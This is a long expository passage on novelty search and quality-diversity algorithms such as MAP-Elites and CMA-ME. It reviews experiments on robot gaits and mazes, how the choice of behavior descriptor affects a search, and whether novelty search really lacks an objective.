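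The team tested this on a real robot with one leg shortened, unpowered or missing, and with two legs missing. Such damage slowed a standard hand-designed gait from 0.24 to about 0.04 meters per second. The new gaits reached median speeds between 0.17 and 0.24 meters per second. Recovery took a median of 8 trials and 66 seconds, although about one run in twenty took longer than 134 seconds. The undamaged robot also found gaits about 30 percent faster than the hand-designed one, in a median of 3 trials.

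Simulations with parts of the method removed suggest that the map mattered most. After 17 trials on a simulated robot with a missing leg, the full method reached a median of 0.26 meters per second. Picking gaits from the map at random still reached 0.21, because nearly every gait in the map was already good. Searching the 36 parameters without a map reached only 0.04.

The choice of descriptor made little difference. Cully and colleagues tried ten others, based on measures such as energy use or leg angles, and the median speed after 17 trials was never more than 17 percent below the median with foot contact. Even six dimensions drawn at random from a list of 63 came within about 4 percent of foot contact. But all 63 described how a walking robot moves, so this test is little evidence about descriptors unrelated to the task.

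In tests with a damaged robotic arm that had to drop a ball into a bin, the method reached the target in every run for 12 of 14 types of damage, but in only 60 and 80 percent of runs for the other two. In the failed runs, the map contained no suitable movement. Cully and colleagues mainly blame the descriptor, which recorded only the gripper's final position and which they had chosen for its simplicity.

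### Many dimensions and expensive evaluations

A grid becomes impractical as the descriptor gains dimensions. With five intervals per dimension, six dimensions give 15,625 cells, but twelve give about 244 million, and 40 million evaluations could fill less than a sixth of them. Most candidates would land in empty cells, so they would rarely compete, and the program would store almost all of them.

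A common remedy is to fix the number of cells instead. The program spreads a chosen number of center points over the behavior space and assigns each candidate to the nearest one. This creates regions called Voronoi cells, and there can be 1,000 whether the space has two dimensions or fifty. But in a large space each cell is also large, so it may contain very different behaviors, and the archive keeps only one of them. *Quality-Diversity Optimization as Multi-Objective Optimization* describes searching within such cells as a persistent challenge.

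Voronoi cells don't reduce the number of evaluations needed to find good candidates. Vassiliades and Mouret (2018), in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, argue that elites with very different behavior often have similar genes, so they occupy only a small part of genotype space. If so, a program can use fewer evaluations by concentrating its search on that part.

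Adaptive sampling is another way to save evaluations. CMA-ME combines MAP-Elites with CMA-ES, an optimizer that draws candidates from a bell-shaped distribution, then shifts and stretches the distribution toward the ones that did well. In CMA-ME, candidates do well if they improve the archive, so the search moves toward regions where it has recently filled cells or replaced elites.

This can make the search leave a region too early. Suppose a cell's elite scores 3 and a new candidate scores 6. The next candidate in that cell has to beat 6, so a score of 7 counts as an improvement of only 1. A later version, CMA-MAE, gives each cell a separate threshold that rises more slowly. If the threshold moves halfway, from 3 to 4.5, the 7 counts as an improvement of 2.5, and the search is more likely to stay in the region. *Discount Model Search for Quality Diversity Optimization in High-Dimensional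 Measure Spaces* (2026) explains that the speed of this adjustment is a setting, and that CMA-MAE is identical to CMA-ME at the maximum speed. In both versions, a candidate still has to beat a cell's elite to replace it.

Some methods go a step further and use gradients to calculate which small changes to a network should raise its fitness. PGA-ME, for example, trains a second network, the critic, to predict future rewards. It uses the critic to improve some of the offspring and produces the others by ordinary mutation. Bendib and colleagues note that this works well when rewards are frequent, but the critic becomes unreliable when they are rare or misleading.

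*Discount Model Search for Quality Diversity Optimization in High-Dimensional Measure Spaces* calls CMA-MAE state of the art among gradient-free methods. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) ranks CMA-ME among the most effective versions of MAP-Elites. *Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm* (2025) treats both methods as state of the art, but says that quality-diversity algorithms often need substantial computing power.

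In tests by Bendib and colleagues, how well quality-diversity methods performed depended heavily on the task. The 18 tasks included simulated walking, a maze for a four-legged robot and moving a cube with a robotic arm. Each run had 200,000 evaluations to fill a grid of 2,500 cells. MAP-Elites, CMA-ME and a gradient-based method all did reasonably well at walking, where rewards are frequent, but methods that search over network weights collapsed when rewards were rare.

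Their own method first trains a network on recordings of varied movement, without any rewards. This network, a behavioral foundation model, turns a list of 50 numbers into a complete way of behaving. MAP-Elites or CMA-ME then searches over those 50 numbers instead of more than 16,000 network weights. The advantage was modest on the easy tasks and very large on the hard ones.

The difference seems to come from combining the recordings with a smaller search space. Ordinary MAP-Elites failed even when it started from networks trained on the same recordings, and so did another method that learned a compact search space from its own archive. Unlike the other methods, the method that combines them needs a suitable collection of recordings before it can start.

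### What do the measures miss?

Researchers usually compare quality-diversity algorithms by their QD-scores. *Overcoming Deceptive Rewards with Quality-Diversity* (Feiden and Garcke, 2023) tested whether a high QD-score also means an algorithm escapes dead ends well. Fitness was closeness to the goal of a maze, so every cul-de-sac was a trap. Each method had six attempts at each of 100 generated mazes.

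MAP-Elites solved 86.8 to 87.8 percent of the mazes, depending on the descriptor, while a standard reinforcement learning algorithm solved about 16 percent. Methods that repeatedly adjust a few networks in the most promising direction solved 18 to 22 percent. These methods found solutions at some point in at least 60 percent of the mazes, but lost many of them because they had no archive to store them.

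The best results came from a version without a grid. It keeps an archive of 72 candidates. Whenever a new candidate exceeds that limit, the program finds the two with the most similar behavior and deletes the one with lower fitness. Every 20 generations, it shrinks the archive to 20 candidates in the same way. With a robot's final position as the behavior descriptor, this version solved 94.2 percent of the mazes.

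The QD-scores did not reflect these differences. Among the MAP-Elites versions, the one with the highest score used a descriptor that recorded the main direction of movement in five successive parts of the run, and the one with the lowest recorded the final position, but both solved 86.8 percent of the mazes. Three versions of the grid-free method had QD-scores between these two and solved more mazes than either. Feiden and Garcke explain that the direction descriptor lets many robots with different routes end up near the goal, where their high fitness raises the total.

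This is a good reason not to use the QD-score to choose a descriptor, since a different descriptor changes what the score adds up. It is a weaker reason not to use the score to compare two algorithms with the same cells, because the score then measures the same thing for both. But a high total can still come from many decent elites, none of which is a solution.

Mouret and Clune had avoided one of these problems by dividing each elite's fitness by the best fitness any algorithm had found in that cell, then averaging the results. This keeps cells where high scores are easy from counting more than others. But the measure requires many earlier runs for comparison, and it still doesn't show whether the search has solved a particular problem.

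*Quality-Diversity Optimization as Multi-Objective Optimization* gets rid of the cells and turns quality-diversity into a problem with thousands of objectives. It spreads a large number of target behaviors, for example 10,000, over the behavior space. A candidate x then receives a separate score for each target bₘ:

vₘ(x) = f(x) · exp(−‖bₘ − b(x)‖² / γ²).

The part in double bars is the distance between the target and the candidate's descriptor, and γ determines how quickly the score falls with distance. A candidate exactly on the target scores its full fitness, and one at distance γ scores about 37 percent of it. The algorithm looks for a small set of candidates in which at least one scores well for each target. Adding up the best score for each target gives a smooth version of the QD-score, in which two almost identical candidates no longer count as different kinds just because a cell boundary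 separates them.

In experiments, this approach was competitive with leading quality-diversity algorithms. It relies on gradients, so both the fitness and the descriptor must change smoothly with the candidate, which rules out many simulations. Each of the thousands of objectives still includes quality, because its score is a multiple of f(x). Users can also give some targets more weight than others. The experiments used equal weights, as quality-diversity research normally does, so every region of the chosen behavior space was treated as equally worth filling.

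## What happens when the behavior space is badly chosen?

Novelty search and quality-diversity algorithms both measure difference in a behavior space that the experimenter chooses. Several researchers have tested how much this choice matters by varying the behavior space while keeping the search algorithm the same. Most used mazes, where a map shows which behaviors lead toward the goal.

### When being different is too easy

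In the hard maze, novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40 runs. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of the outer walls, so that a robot could drive out into the empty area around the maze, novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs. Inside the walls, a robot usually had to get around obstacles to finish somewhere new, but outside it only had to head in a slightly different direction from earlier robots, which takes no skill at navigating. Fitness-based search did no better, with 2 successes in 100 runs.

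Lehman and Stanley's remedy for such vast spaces is a minimal criterion that candidates must meet. They took the idea from natural evolution, where organisms live in very different ways but all have to reproduce. In the maze with missing walls, for example, the program could give a novelty score of zero to any robot that finishes outside, which would have the same effect as restoring the walls. In the two mazes they tested in *Revising The Evolutionary Computation Abstraction* (2010), novelty search with minimal criteria found solutions more consistently than plain novelty search or fitness-based search.

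But the experimenter now has to choose a good criterion. *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* lists several ways this can go wrong. If no candidate in the first population meets the criterion, every novelty score is zero and the search is random until one does, so the experimenter may have to evolve a suitable starting candidate separately. If the criterion is too strict, most mutations violate it and the program wastes those evaluations. The criterion may also rule out some types of solution. A later version starts with a lenient fitness threshold and raises it during the search, which avoids the problem at the start but makes survival depend on fitness again.

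*Minimal Criterion Coevolution* (2017) keeps a minimal criterion but uses no behavior descriptor or novelty archive. Mazes and the robots that navigate them evolve together, and a single run produced a broad range of mazes and successful routes. A bad descriptor can't mislead this kind of search, but the results then depend entirely on the criterion.

### Which behaviors can a descriptor merge?

A descriptor can also distinguish too little. Every descriptor treats some different behaviors as the same. Final position, for example, merges different routes to the same spot. Lehman and Stanley tested the effects of such merging in the hard maze with all its walls in place.

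They first laid a grid over the maze and recorded only the square in which a robot finished. They tried 24 grids, from two by two squares to about 17 million by 17 million, with 40 runs each. Only the two coarsest grids slowed the search much. The four-by-four grid, which distinguishes just 16 behaviors, was the slowest. With it, the search needed 117,107 evaluations on average, about three times as many as with exact positions. Even so, only four of the 960 runs failed to solve the maze within 500,000 evaluations.

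Lehman and Stanley then used the fitness value itself as the descriptor. A robot now counted as new if few others had finished at the same distance from the goal. This version solved the maze in 11 of 40 runs, far fewer than the 39 of 40 with final position as the descriptor. Fitness-based search solved it in 4 of 40, a difference from 11 that is significant in their one-sided test but would not be in a two-sided one.

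The fitness value can distinguish many more than 16 behaviors, but it groups together robots that finish in very different places. A grid square merges robots that finish close together, whereas a fitness value merges all robots that finish at the same distance from the goal, even if they are on opposite sides of a wall. If many robots have already finished in a cul-de-sac 20 units from the goal, a robot that gets partway along the correct detour and also finishes 20 units from the goal earns almost no novelty.

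Lehman and Stanley conclude that merging behaviors harms the search when it hides stepping stones. If a feature of behavior is unrelated to the goal, they think merging is probably better than exploring every variation of it. This is a plausible reading of their results but hard to apply in advance, because they give no precise way to tell which candidates are stepping stones.

### A definition of a candidate's prospects

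In *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*, Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011) define descendant fitness probability as the probability that a candidate x will have a descendant with fitness f after k generations. They consider only mutation, not crossover, so this probability does not depend on the rest of the population.

The calculation starts with the probability G that x will have a particular descendant y:

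G₀(x, y) = 1 if x and y are the same, and 0 otherwise

Gₖ(x, y) = the sum, over all candidates z, of Gₖ₋₁(x, z) · Pr(z mutates into y).

The descendant fitness probability is then

Fₖ(x, f) = the sum of Gₖ(x, y) over all candidates y with fitness f.

Suppose candidates are whole numbers, a candidate's fitness is the number itself, and a mutation subtracts 1, adds 1 or changes nothing, each with probability 1/3. A candidate at 3 can reach 5 in two generations only by going up twice, which has probability 1/9. A candidate at 4 has to go up once and stay put once, in either order, which has probability 2/9. Two candidates have the same prospects if these probabilities match for every fitness value and every number of generations.

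Any two candidates have either the same descriptor or different ones, and either the same prospects or different ones, which gives four cases:

| | Same prospects | Different prospects |
|---|---|---|
| **Different descriptors** | The search explores both, which is redundant | The search can tell them apart, as it should |
| **Same descriptor** | The search saves effort and loses nothing | The search may neglect the more promising one |

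Kistemaker and Whiteson predicted that merging candidates with the same prospects would make the search more efficient. They predicted that merging candidates with different prospects could help only if those prospects were still similar and the candidates had looked quite different before the merger. If two candidates already looked alike, novelty search was unlikely to spend much time on both even without a merger.

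### Two mergers of equal size

To test this, they needed a problem simple enough that they could calculate every candidate's prospects. Each candidate was a set of points on a 100 by 100 grid. All points started in one corner, and a mutation could move each of a point's coordinates by up to 3. The search succeeded when the first point reached the opposite corner. Each version had 70 runs with a limit of 2 million evaluations.

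In the first test, a candidate had four points, but only one mattered. Of the 70 runs, 29 failed when the descriptor included all four points, and 21 failed when it included three. With only the relevant point, the search needed 63,440 evaluations on average. Each extra point multiplies the number of possible behaviors by 10,000, and the search rewards moving an irrelevant point somewhere new as much as moving the relevant one.

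They then folded the grid for the one-point descriptor along the diagonal from the start to the goal, so that mirror-image cells such as (20,70) and (70,20) had the same descriptor. These cells have exactly the same prospects, and the average number of evaluations fell from 63,440 to 27,427.

For comparison, they folded the grid along the other diagonal. This shrank the behavior space by the same amount, but only 6 of 70 runs succeeded. The fold gives the goal the same descriptor as the starting corner, so a candidate approaching the goal looks like one that has hardly moved. These two tests are probably the best evidence that the size of a behavior space matters less than which behaviors it merges.

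Merging neighboring cells into larger squares never helped, as predicted, and it hurt the search when the squares were wider than the largest mutation. With mutations of up to 3, squares 2 cells wide made no difference, but squares 5 cells wide made the search significantly less efficient. A candidate in the middle of a large square cannot leave it in one step, and novelty gives no guidance inside the square. This may also have happened with Lehman and Stanley's four-by-four grid.

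The evidence on merging candidates with different prospects is weaker. On a smaller grid with a wall across part of it, merging cells that looked different but had fairly similar prospects reduced the search effort by more than half. Also merging cells with less similar prospects raised the effort slightly, but these increases were not significant.

### Do extra dimensions hurt?

The 29 failed runs seem to conflict with another of Lehman and Stanley's results. When they recorded a robot's position up to 200 times during a run, giving a descriptor of up to 400 numbers, novelty search still solved the hard maze with no significant loss of performance. They credit NEAT's small starting networks, which lead the search through simple behaviors before chaotic ones.

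Kistemaker and Whiteson suggest a different explanation. A robot's positions at successive moments are closely related, so 400 position values do not describe 400 independent features. The irrelevant points on their grid moved independently of each other, and six irrelevant numbers were enough to make 29 runs fail.

They tested this explanation in three mazes by comparing two descriptors, the robot's final position alone and its position at eight moments. For each maze, they also calculated the average correlation between the final position and the seven earlier ones. As they predicted, the two descriptors did equally well in the hard maze, where the correlation was high, and final position alone did better in the medium maze, where the correlation was lower.

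The third maze, the star maze, did not fit the prediction. The correlation there was 0.55, only slightly higher than in the medium maze, so final position alone should have done better again. Instead, it took substantially more evaluations than the eight positions. Kistemaker and Whiteson suspect that the maze's many narrow corridors are responsible. Many robots got stuck in the same corridor after taking different routes, and a robot's route may affect what its descendants can do. Final position would then treat robots with different prospects as the same. This explanation is reasonable, but they thought of it after seeing the result and did not test it. The several other mazes they tried all fit the prediction.

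Extra dimensions cause another problem for MAP-Elites, because its cells are fixed in advance. *Dominated Novelty Search* (2025) varied the number of descriptor dimensions for a simulated robot and showed that, with more dimensions, a larger share of the grid described behaviors the robot could not produce. MAP-Elites then found fewer of the stepping stones it needed to reach the remaining cells. The paper's own method, which does not use a grid, performed better.

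Robot swarms also show this problem. In one task from *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search*, robots must take turns at a charging station. Some descriptors enlarged the behavior space so much that novelty search became less effective, though combining novelty with fitness reduced the problem. *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics* (2014) evaluates general-purpose descriptors on three tasks for groups of robots. It also adds fitness as a second objective, because vast spaces and irrelevant dimensions can make novelty search perform poorly.

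Experimenters cannot use descendant fitness probability to decide which dimensions to leave out, because calculating it requires the fitness of every possible candidate, and anyone who had that would already know the best one. Kistemaker and Whiteson say finding a good descriptor may in general be as difficult as solving the original problem.

### Variety that does not lead to quality

Irrelevant features cannot always be left out, because they may be what the user wants to see. For example, someone may want walking robots with different numbers of legs, even though changing the number of legs does not by itself produce better walkers. In *Confronting The Challenge Of Quality Diversity*, Pugh, Soros and colleagues (2015) studied how well quality-diversity algorithms perform depending on the alignment between descriptor and quality. A descriptor is aligned if finding new behaviors also tends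 to lead to better ones. Unaligned descriptors often slowed the search for acceptable solutions, but the maze in that study was easy.

Pugh, Soros and Stanley used harder mazes in *Quality Diversity* (2016). They give two signs that a descriptor is aligned with quality: each behavior has only a narrow range of fitness values, and neighboring behaviors have a similar best possible fitness. A robot's final position in a maze has both properties. They also observe that most published quality-diversity work had used unaligned descriptors, because the variety that interests people usually has little to do with quality.

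One experiment compared two descriptors of a robot's behavior. The first was the robot's final position. The second was the compass direction (north, east, south or west) the robot mostly faced in each fifth of the run, which gives 4⁵ = 1,024 possible behaviors. The direction a robot faces is a poor guide to whether it makes progress, and a search can find all 1,024 behaviors without ever reaching the goal.

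The experiment had three mazes, each with several routes to the goal. The small maze was easy. The other two, called gauntlets, had a strict time limit and were chains of smaller mazes, each about as difficult as the small maze or Lehman and Stanley's hard maze. The symmetric gauntlet was the harder of the two because all its routes were about equally difficult.

The experiment had fifteen treatments. Ten came from running five methods with each descriptor separately: novelty search, novelty search with local competition, MAP-Elites and two modified versions of MAP-Elites. Four more used both descriptors, and the last searched only for fitness. Each treatment had 20 runs in each maze, for a total of 900.

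In both gauntlets, all five methods that used direction alone made significantly less progress toward the goal than the plain fitness search, which itself did badly. In the symmetric gauntlet, four of them never found a solution, and the fifth found only two in 20 runs. Every method that included final position did significantly better than the fitness search. The researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons, but the pattern was the same for every method in both mazes.

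In the small maze, three of the 20 runs of ordinary MAP-Elites with the direction descriptor filled all 1,024 cells but had low QD-scores. Many of the robots in those runs had driven around inside the main dead end, facing different ways.

The harm depends on how difficult the maze is. All fifteen treatments solved the small maze in every run, and in Feiden and Garcke's mazes, MAP-Elites did as well with a direction descriptor as with final position. An unaligned descriptor seems fairly safe if other parts of the algorithm, such as competition within cells, are enough to reach the goal.

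A descriptor can also fail when it is aligned with quality. Lehman and Stanley used fitness as the descriptor, which has both signs of alignment that Pugh, Soros and Stanley list, since each behavior corresponds to exactly one fitness value and neighboring behaviors have similar values. Yet it solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs, because it treated robots on opposite sides of a wall as the same. A descriptor therefore has to separate candidates with different prospects as well as lead toward quality.

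### Searching with two descriptors at once

A user who wants variety in direction could search by final position and hope that the robots also face different ways. Pugh, Soros and Stanley tested this by measuring every treatment's QD-score on the 1,024 direction behaviors, whichever descriptor had guided the search. In the small maze, the methods that searched by final position generally scored lower than the best methods that searched by direction. In the easier gauntlet, the two groups scored about the same. In the symmetric gauntlet, the methods that searched by final position scored higher, because the others rarely got far enough to find good robots.

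The researchers solved this by using both descriptors. In the most successful version, each robot receives three scores: the novelty of its final position, the novelty of its sequence of directions, and the number of robots with similar directions that it beats on fitness. A multi-objective algorithm then selects on all three. The first score helps the search get past dead ends, and the other two produce the collection the user wants. The simpler version for MAP-Elites keeps two grids, takes the same number of parents from each, and offers every new candidate to both.

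The version with three scores was among the best at collecting variety in all three mazes. In the symmetric gauntlet, the best method using final position alone eventually matched it but took longer. However, novelty search with final position alone, with or without local competition, made significantly more progress toward solving that maze than the versions with two descriptors.

The two descriptors could also have been joined into one longer list of numbers. Pugh, Soros and Stanley did not test this, but they warned that it would make the behavior space grow exponentially. Morel, Kunimoto and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Acquisition of a Repertoire of Diverse Grasping Trajectories*, later made the comparison on a harder problem, teaching simulated robot arms to pick up objects. Nearly all random arm movements miss the object, so there are at first no grasps to compare. They used four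 descriptors:

- the object's final position, which they recorded for every movement
- the gripper's orientation halfway through, which counted only if the gripper touched the object
- the gripper's position at first contact, which counted only if the grasp succeeded
- the gripper's orientation at first contact, also only for successful grasps

The program fills the next population by repeatedly picking one of the available descriptors at random and selecting the candidate that is most novel by that descriptor. At first it can reward only movements that push the object around. Once some of these movements touch or lift the object, the other descriptors become available.

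Morel and colleagues compared this method with ordinary novelty search and MAP-Elites, which both used a single descriptor that joined all four. In 20 runs of each, with a mug as the object, the method with separate descriptors found successful grasps more often and found a greater variety of them. Novelty search found some grasps but wasted more evaluations, and MAP-Elites generally failed. The large joint space may be one reason, but MAP-Elites also chose its parents at random, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the descriptor. The separate descriptors also helped the search more than the two descriptors in the maze did, because the last two of the four directly reward successful grasps.

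### How far do the mazes carry the conclusion?

Lehman and Stanley, Kistemaker and Whiteson, and Pugh, Soros and Stanley all found that changing only the descriptor can determine whether novelty search succeeds or fails. They also agree that differences in the descriptor should correspond to differences in what a candidate can lead to, and that more detail is neither good nor bad in itself. They disagree mainly about why large descriptors are sometimes harmless. Correlation between features explains more of those results than NEAT's small starting networks do, except in the star maze.

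Mazes make these effects unusually easy to see. The goal is a location, so when behavior is described by a robot's final position, the goal is a point in the behavior space. An experimenter can predict from the map that final position will be a useful descriptor and that direction will not. Experimenters have no such map for a walking robot or a mechanical part. Pugh, Soros and Stanley suggest testing a descriptor by running plain novelty search with it and checking that it beats a search for fitness. This works only if the experimenter has enough computing time for the extra runs and a fitness function to measure success.

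The size of the effect probably doesn't generalize to other tasks. The researchers designed their mazes to be deceptive, so the search depended heavily on novelty to get past the dead ends. By contrast, Cully and colleagues found that the choice of descriptor mattered little for their six-legged robot, although they attributed gaps in some of their robotic arm's maps to a very simple descriptor.

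The maze experiments therefore show that a bad descriptor can make a search perform worse than one using the objective it was meant to replace, but not how often this happens in practice. Outside mazes, people also have less information to guide their choice of descriptor. *Exploring Definitions of Quality and Diversity in Sonic Measurement Spaces* (2025), which applies quality-diversity search to sounds, still cites the finding about alignment, and warns that handmade descriptors require subject expertise and may miss important relationships.

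## Is the objective gone, or only moved into the descriptors?

In the maze experiments, changing only the descriptor could turn a successful novelty search into a failing one. This casts doubt on the idea that novelty search has no objective. If the result depends on the descriptor, and a person picks the descriptor to suit the task, that person's goal may still steer the search in a less obvious way. The argument runs as follows:

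1. No candidate is novel in itself. Its novelty score depends on a descriptor and on a way of measuring the distance between two descriptors.
2. Two descriptors can rank the same candidates in opposite orders.
3. The novelty formula works with either descriptor, and nothing in the algorithm tests which ranking is better.
4. Someone therefore has to choose, and will normally choose according to which differences seem to matter for the task.

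### Robots A and B, ranked the other way

In the earlier worked example, robot A ended at (1,2) and robot B at (8,8), and the archive held robots that had ended at (1,1), (2,1), (2,2) and (9,1). With k = 2 and final position as the descriptor, novelty search selected B.

Now suppose the descriptor is the number of turns a robot made. The archive robots made 6, 7, 6 and 8 turns, A made none, and B made 7. A's two nearest neighbors are both 6 turns away, so A scores 6. B's are 0 and 1 turns away, so B scores 0.5. Novelty search now selects A.

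Using both descriptors doesn't avoid the choice. Suppose the program adds the difference in turns to the straight-line distance between end points. Someone then has to decide how much distance a turn is worth:

| What the program compares | Score of A | Score of B | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final position | 1.00 | 7.78 | B |
| Number of turns | 6.00 | 0.50 | A |
| Both, with a turn worth 1 unit of distance | 7.00 | 8.65 | B |
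| Both, with a turn worth 2 units of distance | 13.00 | 9.15 | A |

These rankings are all reasonable, since people would naturally choose position if they care where the robots end up and turns if they care how the robots drive.

Two extreme cases show how much novelty search depends on the choice of descriptor. If the descriptor is a constant, all distances are zero, so every candidate scores zero and selection is random. If the descriptor distinguishes every program and places them all equally far apart, every untried program gets the top score, and the search comes close to enumerating programs in no useful order. Lehman and Stanley replied to the charge of exhaustive search that many programs share one behavior, but the descriptor determines which programs count as sharing one.

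The same extremes affect MAP-Elites differently. With a single cell, it keeps only the best candidate found so far and becomes a simple hillclimber. With a separate cell for every program, no candidate competes with another, so fitness has no effect.

### The distance is a separate choice

Two people can agree on a descriptor and still disagree about which candidate is more novel, because they may measure distance differently. Raisbeck, Allen and Lee note in *Agent Spaces* (2021) that Lehman and Stanley's experiments used squared distances. Squaring can reverse a ranking. Suppose one candidate's two nearest neighbors are 1 and 5 units away, and another's are both 3.5 units away. The second candidate is more novel by average distance (3.5 versus 3), but the first is more novel by average squared distance (13 versus 12.25).

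Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux (2022), in *Geodesics, Non-linearities and the Archive of Novelty Search*, constructed a more extreme case in which all the behaviors a candidate can reach lie on a tightly wound spiral. Near the outer edge, two points on neighboring turns can be about 0.06 units apart in a straight line but about 5.7 along the curve. The two distances can therefore give contradictory novelty rankings.

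The researchers combined each distance with two ways of encoding a candidate, as an angle or as a length along the spiral. The encoding matters because changing the angle by a fixed amount moves a candidate farther on the outer turns than on the inner ones. They ran novelty search without an archive 20 times for each of the four combinations. The search covered the whole spiral only when distance was measured along the curve and candidates were encoded by length. With the other three combinations, it favored the outer turns.

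A large archive corrected this bias even with the straight-line distance and the angle encoding. Once the archive contained enough candidates from the outside, the inside became novel again and the population moved back. Archives of 50, 100 and 200 entries were too small, and consistent success required more than 1,000. This conflicts with the usual explanation, which Lehman and Stanley also gave, that an archive helps by preventing the search from going back.

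A poorly chosen distance may therefore only slow a search, at least in a bounded space and with enough memory. A descriptor that leaves something out is harder to repair. If the descriptor records only a robot's turns, the program can't detect that the robot has reached a new corner of the maze, whatever its archive contains.

### The case that the goal has moved

Kistemaker and Whiteson, who measured the effects of merging different behaviors, argue that novelty search relies on a form of prior knowledge that is "inherently connected" to fitness. They call this ironic because the method tries to operate independently of fitness. They still consider novelty search a radical and useful approach to deception, but say its use of prior knowledge makes it "not so different from other optimization methods after all".

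Raisbeck and colleagues are more critical, arguing that the exploration, the diversity and the final reward in a novelty search "all rely on the beliefs of the practitioner". If researchers fit the descriptor to each problem by hand, it becomes almost impossible to tell how much of a success is due to the algorithm and how much to the person who set it up. This is a serious problem for comparisons with objective-based search, since a skilled experimenter may have put more useful knowledge into the descriptor than into the fitness function. The walking robot's descriptor, for example, contained information about timing that its fitness function lacked.

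Researchers have tried to avoid the problem by using descriptors that suit any task. Some of these descriptors record many of the states a system passes through, or even the contents of the computer's memory. Raisbeck and colleagues discuss another option, which they call primitive behavior. The program records what action a candidate takes in each situation in a set, and the distance between two candidates is a weighted sum of the differences between their actions.

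But someone still has to choose the situations and the weights, so the researchers concede that primitive behavior remains somewhat subjective. If there are finitely many situations, one can give each some weight, but then two candidates may count as different because of a situation that neither ever encounters. Because a general descriptor is not fitted to any particular task, it also cannot leave out differences that are irrelevant to the task at hand, which brings the search closer to enumeration.

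In practice, most descriptors still come from people who know the task. *Discovering and Exploiting Sparse Rewards in a Learned Behavior Space* (2021) describes a hand-designed behavior space as central to novelty search and says that designing it requires prior knowledge of both the system and the task. *Discrete Gene Crossover Accelerates Solution Discovery in Quality-Diversity Algorithms* (2026) still describes MAP-Elites descriptors as set by expert users.

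### How much of the goal is in a descriptor?

Choosing a descriptor takes less knowledge than writing a good fitness function. Kistemaker and Whiteson explain that the designer has to know which features of behavior affect fitness, but not how they affect it. But shaping a fitness function to reward intermediate steps requires knowing what those steps are.

In the maze, the fitness function f = b − d depends on the goal's location, because d is the distance to the goal. Final position, used as a descriptor, encodes only that the goal is a place. If the goal moves to another corner, the fitness function has to change and different corridors become traps, but the descriptor stays the same.

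This reply works better for a usable descriptor than for an efficient one. Knowing that position matters was enough to solve the hard maze. But to merge behaviors without losing anything, a designer must know which candidates have the same prospects, and this depends on the goal. On Kistemaker and Whiteson's grid, for example, the helpful fold ran along the line from the start to the goal. Tuning a descriptor for speed is therefore likely to build in more information about the goal.

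Another reply is that nobody made the claim the critics are attacking. Lehman and Stanley said from the start that the measure of novelty must fit the task, and that novelty search is best suited to domains with deceptive objectives, intuitive descriptors and natural limits on behavior. However, their paper also describes the method as having "no concept of fitness or a final objective". This accurately describes how the algorithm selects candidates, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the designer's goal plays no part.

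The best practical reply is that one descriptor can serve many goals. Doncieux and colleagues consider a robot that must adapt to conditions nobody knows in advance. They argue that, without any clue about which behaviors will be useful, the best preparation is to reach as much of the behavior space as possible, as evenly as possible. In the same way, the six-legged robot's map of gaits helped with several kinds of damage.

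A descriptor can cover a family of later goals, but someone has to choose that family, because the goals must be of a kind that the descriptor can express. Doncieux and colleagues note that using a robot's final orientation as the descriptor would not prepare it for navigating a maze. Raisbeck and colleagues add that a feature related to reward in one problem may have the opposite relation if the rewards or the environment change.

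*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) contrasts objective-based search, which moves toward a final solution, with novelty search, which moves away from states it has already visited. A designer can use their view of what matters to define the descriptor space without setting any point in it as the goal.

These replies limit the argument's conclusion but do not refute it. The designer's purpose enters through the descriptor, but usually as a judgment about which differences matter. A descriptor such as final position contains much less than a full objective. Fitness used as a descriptor, which Lehman and Stanley also tried, contains the whole objective, and most published descriptors probably fall between the two.

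### What does novelty search tend toward?

Doncieux, Laflaquière and Coninx (2019), in *Novelty search*, propose that over time novelty search behaves more and more like uniform random search in the behavior space the experimenter has chosen. This would be useful because a program normally cannot sample behaviors directly. They found their model consistent with a classic novelty search experiment, which supports the claim but doesn't prove it.

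If they are right, the long-run target is an even spread, and what counts as even depends on the descriptor. Suppose a group of robots can drive anywhere in a circular field. If the descriptor is a robot's final position, an even spread puts a quarter of the robots within half the radius of the center, because that region has a quarter of the area. If the descriptor is only the final distance from the center, an even spread puts half of them there.

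The long-run result also doesn't show how long the search takes to get there. Irrelevant features caused many failures on Kistemaker and Whiteson's grid, although truly uniform samples would have hit the goal equally often with or without those features.

Wiegand (2020), in *Population-Based Novelty Searches Can Converge*, directly disputes the claim that novelty search has no objective. Wiegand argues that the search is really looking for a good archive, and that a good archive has two properties. It covers the space, so that no point is far from an entry, and it is efficiently packed, so that the entries are not too close together. In the theory of nearest neighbors, a set A is

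- an ε-cover if every point in the space is less than ε from some member of A,
- an ε-packing if any two members of A are more than 2ε apart, and
- an ε-net if it is both an ε-cover and an (ε/2)-packing.

For example, suppose an archive covers the line from 0 to 10 with entries at 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. Every point on the line is within 1 of an entry, and the entries are at least 2 apart, so the archive is an ε-net for ε = 1.1. Adding an entry at 4 would leave it only 1 away from the entries at 3 and 5, without reducing the largest gap.

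This objective applies to the archive as a whole. A single candidate still has no fixed score, because its novelty changes as the archive grows. Saying that novelty search has no objective is therefore misleading unless the claim is about individual candidates.

Wiegand also tested whether novelty search keeps spreading in an unbounded five-dimensional space, with 50 runs for each setup. Every version with a separate population converged within 500 generations, meaning that the archive became denser without covering more of the space. The version that drew its parents from the archive took longer.

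These experiments are weak evidence that novelty search stops finding new things, because Wiegand estimated packing as half the largest distance between two entries, while packing as defined above depends on the smallest. The argument that the archive has an implicit objective doesn't depend on the experiments, since it follows from the rule that only sufficiently distant candidates may enter. Wiegand also measured distance between genotypes instead of behaviors, but argues that this affects the form the objective takes in a given problem, not whether one exists. In an ordinary novelty search, its form depends on the descriptor and the distance measure.

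### Proofs that use a well-chosen descriptor

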